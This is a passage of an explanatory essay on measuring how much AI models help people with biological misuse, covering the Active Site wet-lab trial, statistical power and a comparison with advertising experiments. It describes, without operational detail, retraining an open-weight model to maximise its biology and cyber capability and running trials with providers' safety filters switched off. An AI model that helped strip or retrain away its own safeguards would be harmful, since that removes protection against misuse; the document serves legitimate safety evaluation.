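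Experts can tell good advice from bad, and AI may be well suited to supply the particular pieces of knowledge they lack. If this is right, experts will benefit from a new model well before novices do, and a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get its warning too late.

The critics also doubt that volunteers behave like attackers. Someone paid by the hour may give up where a determined person would not, and may never learn to use the model well. Righetti accepts much of this and wants researchers to pilot trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

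Experts also differ so much from one another that two small groups may not be comparable. One proposed solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half the experts start with AI. Each expert then serves as their own control. An expert who starts with AI may still carry what they learned into the second task, so the comparison isn't perfect.

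Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, use no human participants. They studied gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. Developers of such models had often estimated the danger from how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace's team objects that this tests only the released version, which a capable attacker could retrain.

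Before the release, the team therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation.

This method is useful because it can set an upper limit. If the most dangerous version anyone could make is still below a worrying level, it matters much less how well a volunteer does with the ordinary version. But the limit is only as reliable as the elicitation, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have fallen short because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools.

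A worst-case test also can't show that a model has crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, because that threshold depends on how much the model adds to what novices could do without it, and measuring that would require evidence about people.

eBay's search advertising provides the parallel here. It won over new buyers but hardly affected frequent ones, so the average described neither group well. Critics of novice trials are making the same point about averages, but they expect the experienced group to gain the most. At eBay that group gained least because its members would have bought anyway. Experts may likewise gain little on tasks they can already do, so the critics' case is strongest for tasks that defeat experts too.

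### What they disagree about

Observational estimates of advertising's effects are usually too high. For AI misuse, the direction of the error depends on the estimate. Righetti thinks benchmark scores led most experts to overestimate the risk from mid-2025 models, but that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. An interviewee in research by Paskov and colleagues gives a reason to expect trials to underestimate them. A trial measures how well people use AI today, whereas a company deciding on a release often wants to know how well people will use it in a few years.

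Refusal rates make a downloadable model look safer than it is. Wallace's comparison with rival models, however, overestimated what gpt-oss would add, because the team retrained only its own model and so underestimated what attackers could already get elsewhere.

**Can trials be large enough?** Righetti thinks the main obstacle is skilled staff, not money. The trial of 153 novices took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, while the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks are $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The Los Alamos researchers doubt that formal testing suits such varied people. This objection is weaker than it looks, because random assignment doesn't require people to be alike, and a larger sample averages out the noise their differences add. Their other objection, that nobody has agreed on what counts as success, is more serious because a larger sample wouldn't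 fix it.

**Can the control group be kept from using AI?** The same interviewee from Paskov's research points out that the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas control participants with internet access can easily cheat by using AI. Paying participants for success would make them more like motivated attackers, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

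Critics of novice trials think that blocking email and forums makes both arms unrealistic. They would let both arms use every other tool a real attacker might use, and give AI to only one. But this would also give the control arm more ways to reach a chatbot. Worst-case tests avoid this problem because they have no control participants, but someone still has to decide which existing tools and models to compare against.

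**Is the average effect the right quantity?** Paskov's team notes that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, which an average can hide. What matters in the end is the number of additional successful attacks. If $n_g$ people in group $g$ would attempt one, and AI raises their chance of success by $\tau_g$, then

$$\text{additional successes} = \sum_g n_g\,\tau_g$$

A trial's average weights each group by its share of the volunteers, when the weights should be the numbers who would try.

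Defenders of novice trials stress the size of $n_g$. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass casualties. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, but only 0.2 of them, on average, would be among its 200,000 biology PhDs. If AI raised those experts' chances of success by 20 percentage points, it would add 0.04 successes. Raising novices' chances by about 0.013 percentage points, or one extra success in 7,500 attempts, would add the same number.

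So the argument for studying novices also implies that an effect far too small for any feasible trial to detect could still matter. The sum leaves out how much damage each attack would do, and critics of novice trials expect an expert's attack to do far more.

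## Biology: what trials with a control group showed against benchmarks and usage data

In 2025, two groups of researchers gave the same generation of AI models to people with little training in biology and compared their performance with that of people who had only the internet. The people with AI were more than three times as likely to answer written questions correctly, but no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks in a laboratory.

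The laboratory trial also produced the kinds of evidence that people fall back on when they have no trial, such as usage logs and participants' opinions of the AI. We can check each of these against the randomised result, as Gordon and colleagues did with Facebook's records of its users. (The parallel with advertising is again an inference.)

### Early studies

The first controlled studies tested people's written answers and plans. In OpenAI's 2024 study of 100 people, half biologists with PhDs and half students, answers were slightly better with access to GPT-4, but the differences were not statistically significant. The same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

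Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail to carry out even a good plan. The Los Alamos pilot had novices work in a laboratory, but ten participants were too few to show how much AI helped.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the much larger wet-lab trial that Righetti worked on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, who were recruited around Boston and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both AI and the internet, and 76 to a control group with access to the internet only. The trial lasted eight weeks and included 39 four-hour sessions.

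Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an objective for each task, but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence. Completing all three was the primary outcome, the result the researchers had agreed in advance to judge the trial by.

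The team tried to keep AI out of the control arm. The two arms worked in separate rooms on laptops the team supplied, and the team blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries on the control arm's laptops. When asked afterwards, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, four admitted to using it once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who scored their samples did not.

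The AI arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

The table gives the share of each arm that succeeded. (Some of these percentages are worked out from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.)

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
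|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, all three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. Two more completions in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, so the trial had less statistical power than planned.

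The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture (growing cells). The AI arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. But the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance ($P = 0.059$), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and so makes significance easier to reach.

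Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, so a task with many successes helps to estimate the effect on a task with few. It also allows for some participants being better than others at every task. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit.

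The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the AI arm did slightly worse on it, because the nine successes there affect the estimate much less than the 95 in cell culture. Combining tasks this way is a reasonable use of sparse data, but the researchers chose it only after seeing how few people had finished, and it relies on the tasks having something in common. It is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

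The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these, more people in the AI arm than in the control arm reached the step. The AI arm was behind only at the last step in assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead can show up again at each later step. When the researchers analysed each task separately, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

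### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the core sequence was 27% with AI and 12% without it.

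The trial was precise enough to contradict that forecast. The AI arm's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the control arm's, with a 95% interval for the difference from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The forecasts implied a 15-point advantage, well outside that interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The interval still includes a doubling of the control arm's 6.6% success rate, so how reassuring the result is depends on whether a small absolute increase matters.

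The virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% with AI and 30% without, compared with the superforecasters' 16% and 8%. The two groups expected AI to add similar amounts, about 10 and 8 percentage points. The virologists were further off mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. A forecast of success with AI can therefore be badly wrong even if the forecaster is roughly right about how much AI adds.

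Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### The same generation of models on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices without laboratory work and found that AI made a much bigger difference. The 57 participants worked on eight benchmarks of difficult written and coding problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They got about 5% right with the internet alone and just over 17% when they could also use several AI models.

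The paper's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a success rate of 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of about 18%. As a ratio of success rates, the effect is roughly 3.4, which is still above 2.62, the top of the interval for the core laboratory sequence.

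The evidence is thinner than eight benchmarks might suggest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. This resembles a crossover design, but alternating isn't random assignment. The other 47 participants typically did one coding or design task each. These weaknesses probably don't account for gaps as large as the one on a virology test, where novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without.

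The exception was a virology design problem on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had given the participants the scientific paper behind the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read the right source rather than find it. If they are right, some of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from finding information, and a control group with better sources would have needed AI less. The explanation is uncertain, because the models did not have the paper and sometimes refused to help.

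### What the benchmark scores left out

Righetti notes in an article for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in both studies, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Even so, a novice with o3 was not like a novice with an expert at their side, and the two studies help to explain why.

People don't get the full benefit of a model's ability when they use it. On a molecular biology test in Zhang's study, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the figures were 61% and 42%. Many participants would have scored higher if they had copied the best model's answers.

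The gap between how models score alone and how novices score when using them varies too much for a simple correction. On a test about human pathogens, the models alone and the novices using them both averaged 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Part of that advantage may not be real, because a few participants found the exam's questions in full online.

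Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang's team had expert scores. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had much more time.

Models of the same generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on written questions but produced at most a modest improvement in the laboratory. Novices without AI also did better than any benchmark could have indicated. More than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at growing cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor, so even perfect AI advice could have raised that success rate by no more than 45 percentage points.

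### Heavy users and light users

To find out whether its model helped people, an AI company might check whether those who used it more succeeded more often. Active Site's data allow a version of this test. Usage over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

Heavier use did not reliably predict success. In cell culture, a participant whose usage per session was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The odds ratio for the number of images participants uploaded to the models was 0.95.

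Hong and colleagues think this counts against a simple relationship in which more AI use produces more success. The data are too weak to establish that, because the interval is wide and nobody assigned participants to use AI more or less. Someone whose cells keep dying has a reason to send more messages, while someone who succeeds quickly can stop. This pushes the estimate down, the opposite of activity bias in advertising. Motivation may push it up, as in the invented example of motivated and casual users. The two biases could cancel out, leaving no visible relationship even if the advice was useful.

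YouTube searches show how such a comparison could mislead. Among control participants, each additional standard deviation of YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success in cell culture (0.99 to 2.67). An analyst with only the logs might conclude that YouTube helps novices more than AI does. That may be true, but participants in both arms could use YouTube, so the trial could not measure its effect.

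The researchers also gave participants a test of non-verbal reasoning. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had almost twice the odds of success in cell culture. An AI company would rarely have such scores for its users, and it could not usually tell from its logs whether they succeeded.

### What participants believed

Asking people whether AI helped them is cheaper than running a trial. Active Site's researchers surveyed both groups in their trial in weeks two and eight. Between the two surveys, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

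A survey at the end of the trial would therefore have given different results depending on which participants it included. No participant could see how they would have done in the other arm. Those in the AI arm could remember the bad advice they had received, while those in the control arm could remember their own difficulties and imagine an assistant that would have solved them. The trial's estimates suggest that AI helped modestly at most, so the control arm's growing confidence in it was probably less accurate than the AI arm's view.

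Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is useful for designing a tool for novices, because novices may learn a manual skill more easily from a demonstration than from text. But a popular resource can add little if people could have found a substitute.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy in Zhang's study. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

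### Counting only the people who attended

Some participants dropped out of the Active Site trial or missed many sessions. The main analysis included everyone randomly assigned, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. Another analysis included only the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, usually by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded in cell culture, and the difference became statistically significant ($P = 0.025$).

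The underlying counts show what changed.

| Cell culture | AI and internet | Internet only | Extra successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 11 |
| Good attenders only | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 11 |

The AI arm had 11 more successes in both analyses. Leaving out the poor attenders removed two successes and about ten failures from each arm. The 11 extra successes were a larger share of the smaller group, so the difference grew from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

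This would be a fair estimate of the effect on regular attenders if AI had no influence on who attended. The arms lost similar numbers, 13 and 12, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such an influence. AI might have kept some struggling participants from giving up, while others left because they were tired of its mistakes. The regular attenders in the two arms would then be different kinds of people, bringing back the selection bias that random assignment had removed. An advertiser would face the same problem if it dropped everyone who stopped visiting its site during a campaign, because the advertisement may have affected who kept visiting.

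The result can be adjusted for people who never used the AI without selecting participants by attendance. Two of the 77 people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without opening it, so 75 received the treatment. The usual adjustment divides the 13.6-point difference by 75/77, which gives 13.9 points. Most of the increase to 17.2 therefore comes from excluding people who had used the AI but attended too little. Excluding poor attenders barely changed the ratio for the core sequence, which was 0.79 for everyone and 0.80 for good attenders.

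### Why AI did not help with assembling DNA

The trial's result had at least two plausible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice and cannot get from text, or the models of mid-2025 may have given bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used the transcripts and participants' notebooks to investigate what explained the result in the DNA task.

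Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose a design on a computer, including the right components and a suitable method. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as if almost everyone who failed had failed in the hands-on work.

However, many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt, they found that only 33 had chosen the right components, and only 29 of those had also chosen a method that could work. The overall success rate is the product of three stages:

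$$\frac{60}{77} \times \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} = \frac{12}{77} \approx 16\%$$

In the last stage, 12 of the 29 people with a workable design succeeded (41%). Under the original count, the rate would have been 12 of 56 (21%). Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and the models' errors in the design stage were a larger one.

This recoding covers only the AI arm, so we cannot say whether 41% is high or low. Fourteen of the 76 control participants completed the task. If 29 of the 76 had a workable design, as in the AI arm, then 48% of those 29 completed the task, and AI would have made little difference to the designs. If 50 had one, the figure was 28%, and people with AI would have produced far fewer workable designs than people without it but carried them out more successfully.

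Even a complete count would not give a clean comparison of manual skill. People who arrive at a workable design are probably more able or more careful than those who don't, and AI may change which people arrive at one. This is the same problem as with the good attenders.

Wrong advice also cannot explain the null result by itself, because the control arm received no AI advice and did about as well. Either the models' mistakes cancelled out the help they gave, or people using the internet made as many mistakes. Hong and colleagues reported that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, which would favour the second explanation, but that comparison used the more generous coding.

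The reanalysis shows how better models could change the result. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable design, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is probably too high, since the 31 people who lacked a workable design may also have been worse at lab work. Still, better design advice could in principle produce a sizeable effect in the laboratory, even if nobody's manual skill improved.

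### Newer models and the missing second trial

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. These changes should matter most to novices, who are less able than experts to spot a wrong answer or phrase a good question. But the finding is about the quality of the models' advice, not what people manage to do with it.

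People may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although they could have shown the models photographs of a failed experiment. METR also notes that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, Active Site supplied a laboratory and all the materials, and broke the work into separate tasks, which is help that somebody working alone would not have.

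SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that inexperience offers much protection. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The control arm's results partly support them, since novices with no teacher and no AI had a 55% success rate in cell culture. But their success rate on the core sequence was 6.6%, so succeeding at one basic skill was much easier than succeeding at three.

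Other recent evidence does not settle whether newer models would help novices more. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship model as highly capable on biology benchmarks but not distinctly better than its predecessors. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks are closer to what a novice at the bench would need help with, but the benchmark still tests the model without a person. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that scientists use AI heavily but get less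 help from it in the laboratory. That is consistent with the Active Site result, although working scientists differ greatly from novices.

Nobody appears to have published another wet-lab trial with a control arm since February 2026. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many people in the AI arm had worked from a design that could not succeed.

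## How many participants a trial needs to detect uplift

Only nine of the 153 people in Active Site's trial completed the core sequence, too few to tell whether the model was useless or doubled people's chances of completing it. Advertising experiments are often just as imprecise, even with millions of customers, because the effects are tiny compared with the ordinary variation in sales. In uplift trials the effects may be large, but few people take part and even fewer succeed.

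### Small effects in noisy sales data

Lewis and Rao use the typical campaign described earlier to work out how many people an experiment needs. The campaign raises sales by 35 cents per person, while customers' spending has a standard deviation of $75. The advertising costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. The extra sales therefore bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, a 25% return on the advertising.

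Let $\Delta$ be the effect on average sales, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $N$ the number of people in each arm. By chance, the measured difference between the arms will miss the true effect by a typical amount called the standard error, which here is $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$. Dividing the effect by the standard error gives the expected $t$-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

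With two million users, half in each arm, the expected $t$ is 3.30. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a $t$ of about 1.65, so the experiment has roughly 95% power. With 200,000 users, the expected $t$ is 1.04, and the experiment misses the effect almost three quarters of the time.

The same ratio gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in spending that the advertisement explains. Each arm's average lies half of $\Delta$ from the overall average, so

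$$R^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.35}{75}\right)^2 = 0.0000054$$

These calculations only concern whether the advertisement had any effect. An advertiser usually wants to know whether it made money, and this campaign breaks even at 28 cents. With two million users, the expected $t$ for the 7 cents above that is 0.66. Because $t$ grows with the square root of the sample size, raising it to 3 would take about 41 million users.

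The 25 real experiments that Lewis and Rao analysed had the same difficulty. Ten were large enough to reliably detect the effect of a campaign that broke even, but only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from zero, and the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to do so. The median standard error for the return was 26 percentage points, so the median 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, was about 100 points wide.

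Tracking customers for longer doesn't necessarily help, because the effect fades while the noise continues. Adding another week makes $t$ smaller if that week's effect is less than half the average effect of the previous weeks. A huge audience isn't always enough either. Lewis and Rao imagine randomly choosing which Super Bowl viewers see an advertisement. To distinguish a 10% return from zero, a firm with 50% margins would need annual revenue above about $2.1 billion to afford the slot, but below about $3.5 billion for the effect to stand out from its other sales. No firm with the same margins could distinguish a 5% return from zero.

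### Selection errors larger than the effect

Observational estimates have the same noise and also selection bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. If an unrecorded difference between exposed and unexposed people explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in spending, it shifts the estimate by $2\sigma\sqrt{R^2}$. A difference that explains only one ten-thousandth of the variation shifts it by $1.50, more than four times the true effect. An analyst would need to know almost everything that affects spending to rule out such an error. Lewis and Rao contrast this with research on how schooling affects wages, where the selection error is typically about an eighth of the effect.

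Their 2013 draft also includes an example in which the selection error is 600 times the effect. An advertisement costs half a cent per viewer and each sale brings in $30 of profit, so the campaign breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. They then suppose that the people targeted have a "10% higher baseline purchase probability". Dividing 0.10 by 1/6,000 gives 600, but that is correct only if the gap is 10 percentage points, such as 15% against 5%. If 1% of other people buy and the targeted group is 10% more likely to, the gap is 0.1 percentage points and the error is six times the effect, which is still large enough to make the estimate useless.

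This argument applies less strongly to AI misuse. If AI doubled the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's control arm, access to AI would explain about 1.2% of the variation in success, more than 2,000 times the share in the advertising example. An unrecorded difference that explained one ten-thousandth of the variation would shift the estimate by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with an effect of 6.6 points. Selection bias is still dangerous in misuse data because people who choose to use AI may differ greatly from those who don't.

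### Rare successes

When each participant either succeeds or fails, the variation depends on the success rates themselves. Suppose the true rate is $p_0$ in the control arm and $p_1$ in the AI arm. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The table shows how many participants a trial needs to detect a doubling.

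| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm | Expected successes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 16 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 | 21 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 |

The sample grows almost 300-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the expected number of control successes hardly changes. Precision depends mainly on the number of successes rather than the number of participants. Active Site's control arm had five successes.

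*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by the Los Alamos group, seems to conflict with this. It recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can do, since AI cannot add much if most people succeed anyway. That is good advice if AI adds a fixed number of percentage points, because detecting a rise from zero to 20% takes 32 people per arm, while a rise from 55% to 75% takes 86. But if AI multiplies people's chances of success, harder tasks need far larger trials, as the table shows. Researchers may not know which pattern to expect until they run the trial.

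The required sample also depends on the size of the effect the trial needs to detect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. From a baseline of 6.6%, detecting that increase takes only 53 people per arm, fewer than Active Site had. Detecting a doubling would take 526 per arm. The same trial can therefore meet their standard or fall far short of it, depending on how large an increase has to be to raise safety concerns, which is a judgement about risk that can't be made from statistics alone.

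*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information. At its stricter significance threshold of 0.005 and 80% power, a trial needs between 167 and 296 people per arm to detect an effect of that size. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as testing its overall effect.

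### What Active Site planned for

Hong and colleagues calculated a sample size in advance. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. For 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, they needed about 75 people per arm. They recruited that many, but the trial was underpowered because the assumptions were wrong.

| Task | Assumed without AI | Observed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed with AI |
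|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed rate for growing cells without AI was nearly right, but the other two assumed control rates were more than three times too high. Outside forecasters' median predictions of 12% and 27% would have been a somewhat better guide. They imply about 115 people per arm for the same power, which is still too few for the rates that occurred.

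Hong and colleagues later used the observed control rate to estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with AI. If AI had roughly doubled the success rate, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times out of three.

A trial with 318 people per arm is possible, but at Active Site's cost per participant it would come to almost $8 million. The true figure should be lower, since Righetti reports in the METR article that most of the costs were fixed. Laboratory space and staff could still be harder to find than funding.

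### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also makes the effects a study detects look too large. A small study has a large standard error, so only a large estimate can be statistically significant. If the true effect is modest, the estimate is significant only when chance has pushed it up. Lewis and Rao note this problem and cite the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who call the size of the overstatement the exaggeration factor.

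In the experiment with 200,000 users, the standard error is 34 cents and only estimates above 55 cents are significant. Those estimates would average about 76 cents, more than twice the true value of 35 cents. An advertiser who acted on a 76-cent estimate would expect a return of about 170%, when the true return is 25%.

Any significant result in Active Site's trial would also have overstated a true doubling. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. A true doubling would have produced about ten.

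An uplift study that Anthropic published with its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model may have exaggerated the model's effect. In a table compiled by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI users in that study scored 2.1 times as high as the control group on a planning task, a significant difference. When a later Anthropic study included the same model on the same kind of task, the ratio was 1.5 and not significant. The participants or scoring may have changed, so exaggeration is only one possible explanation. But replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

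Ratios are especially unstable when few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing performance with AI by performance without it. If performance without AI is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But if 6.6% of people can do the task unaided, a control arm of ten has a 51% chance of containing no successes. One success in the AI arm would then make the ratio infinite, even if AI had no effect. Some earlier studies in their table had only eight or ten people per condition.

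### Getting more from each participant

Adjusting for measurements taken before the experiment can remove some of the noise. Past sales are the best predictor of future sales, and Lewis and Rao found that they reduced the variance by up to 40%. Even a 50% reduction would shrink the standard error by only 29%, because the standard error depends on the square root of the variance:

$$1-\sqrt{1-0.5} \approx 0.29$$

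This is as useful as doubling the number of participants. Uplift researchers are unlikely to gain as much, because novices have no past successes to measure. At Active Site, the best candidate for adjustment was the reasoning test. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly double the odds of growing cells successfully. If that relationship held generally, adjusting for the test would remove about a tenth of the variance in results for growing cells, but only a few per cent for the core sequence. A short practical test before random assignment might remove more.

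Advertisers can also gain statistical power by spending more on each person, because a larger effect is easier to detect. An uplift trial could do the equivalent by training participants thoroughly in using AI, and Hong and colleagues suggest more training for future trials. The result would then apply to well-trained users, just as a concentrated advertising test measures the effect of heavier spending than the firm may want.

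Graded scores contain more information than pass-or-fail results. In the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, 527 participants wrote plans that experts scored without knowing who had used AI. The study had three groups for each of four kinds of weapon, so a typical group had about 45 people. Comparing 45 people who had AI from the start with 90 who did not gives 80% power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

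However, the study's decision rule made detection harder. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.7 standard deviations. They also required the improvement to be at least 10% of the scoring range and to appear both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they revised an old one. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting corrected and uncorrected results together.

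Time is another finely graded outcome. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that AI agents significantly reduced the time five participants spent trying to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. Assigning several papers to each person gives more data than one attempt each, but the result still describes only five people. The sample was too small to show whether agents helped more in some scientific fields than in others.

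Measuring intermediate steps offers a similar gain, because more people complete the early parts of a task than the whole of it, but a trial may still lack power. Detecting the 13.6-point difference that Active Site observed in growing cells would take about 200 people per arm, even though more than half of the participants succeeded. A larger problem is that progress on a step may not lead to completion. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm was ahead at every step of assembling DNA except the last, where it was behind. Participants in that arm also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but many of them were working from designs that could not succeed.

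eBay's experience with clicks was similar. When it stopped advertising on searches that didn't name the company, it lost clicks but had no measurable loss of sales. Before using a step as a substitute for completion, researchers therefore need evidence that an AI model which improves the step also improves completion. It isn't enough that people who pass the step are more likely to finish, since able people do better at both.

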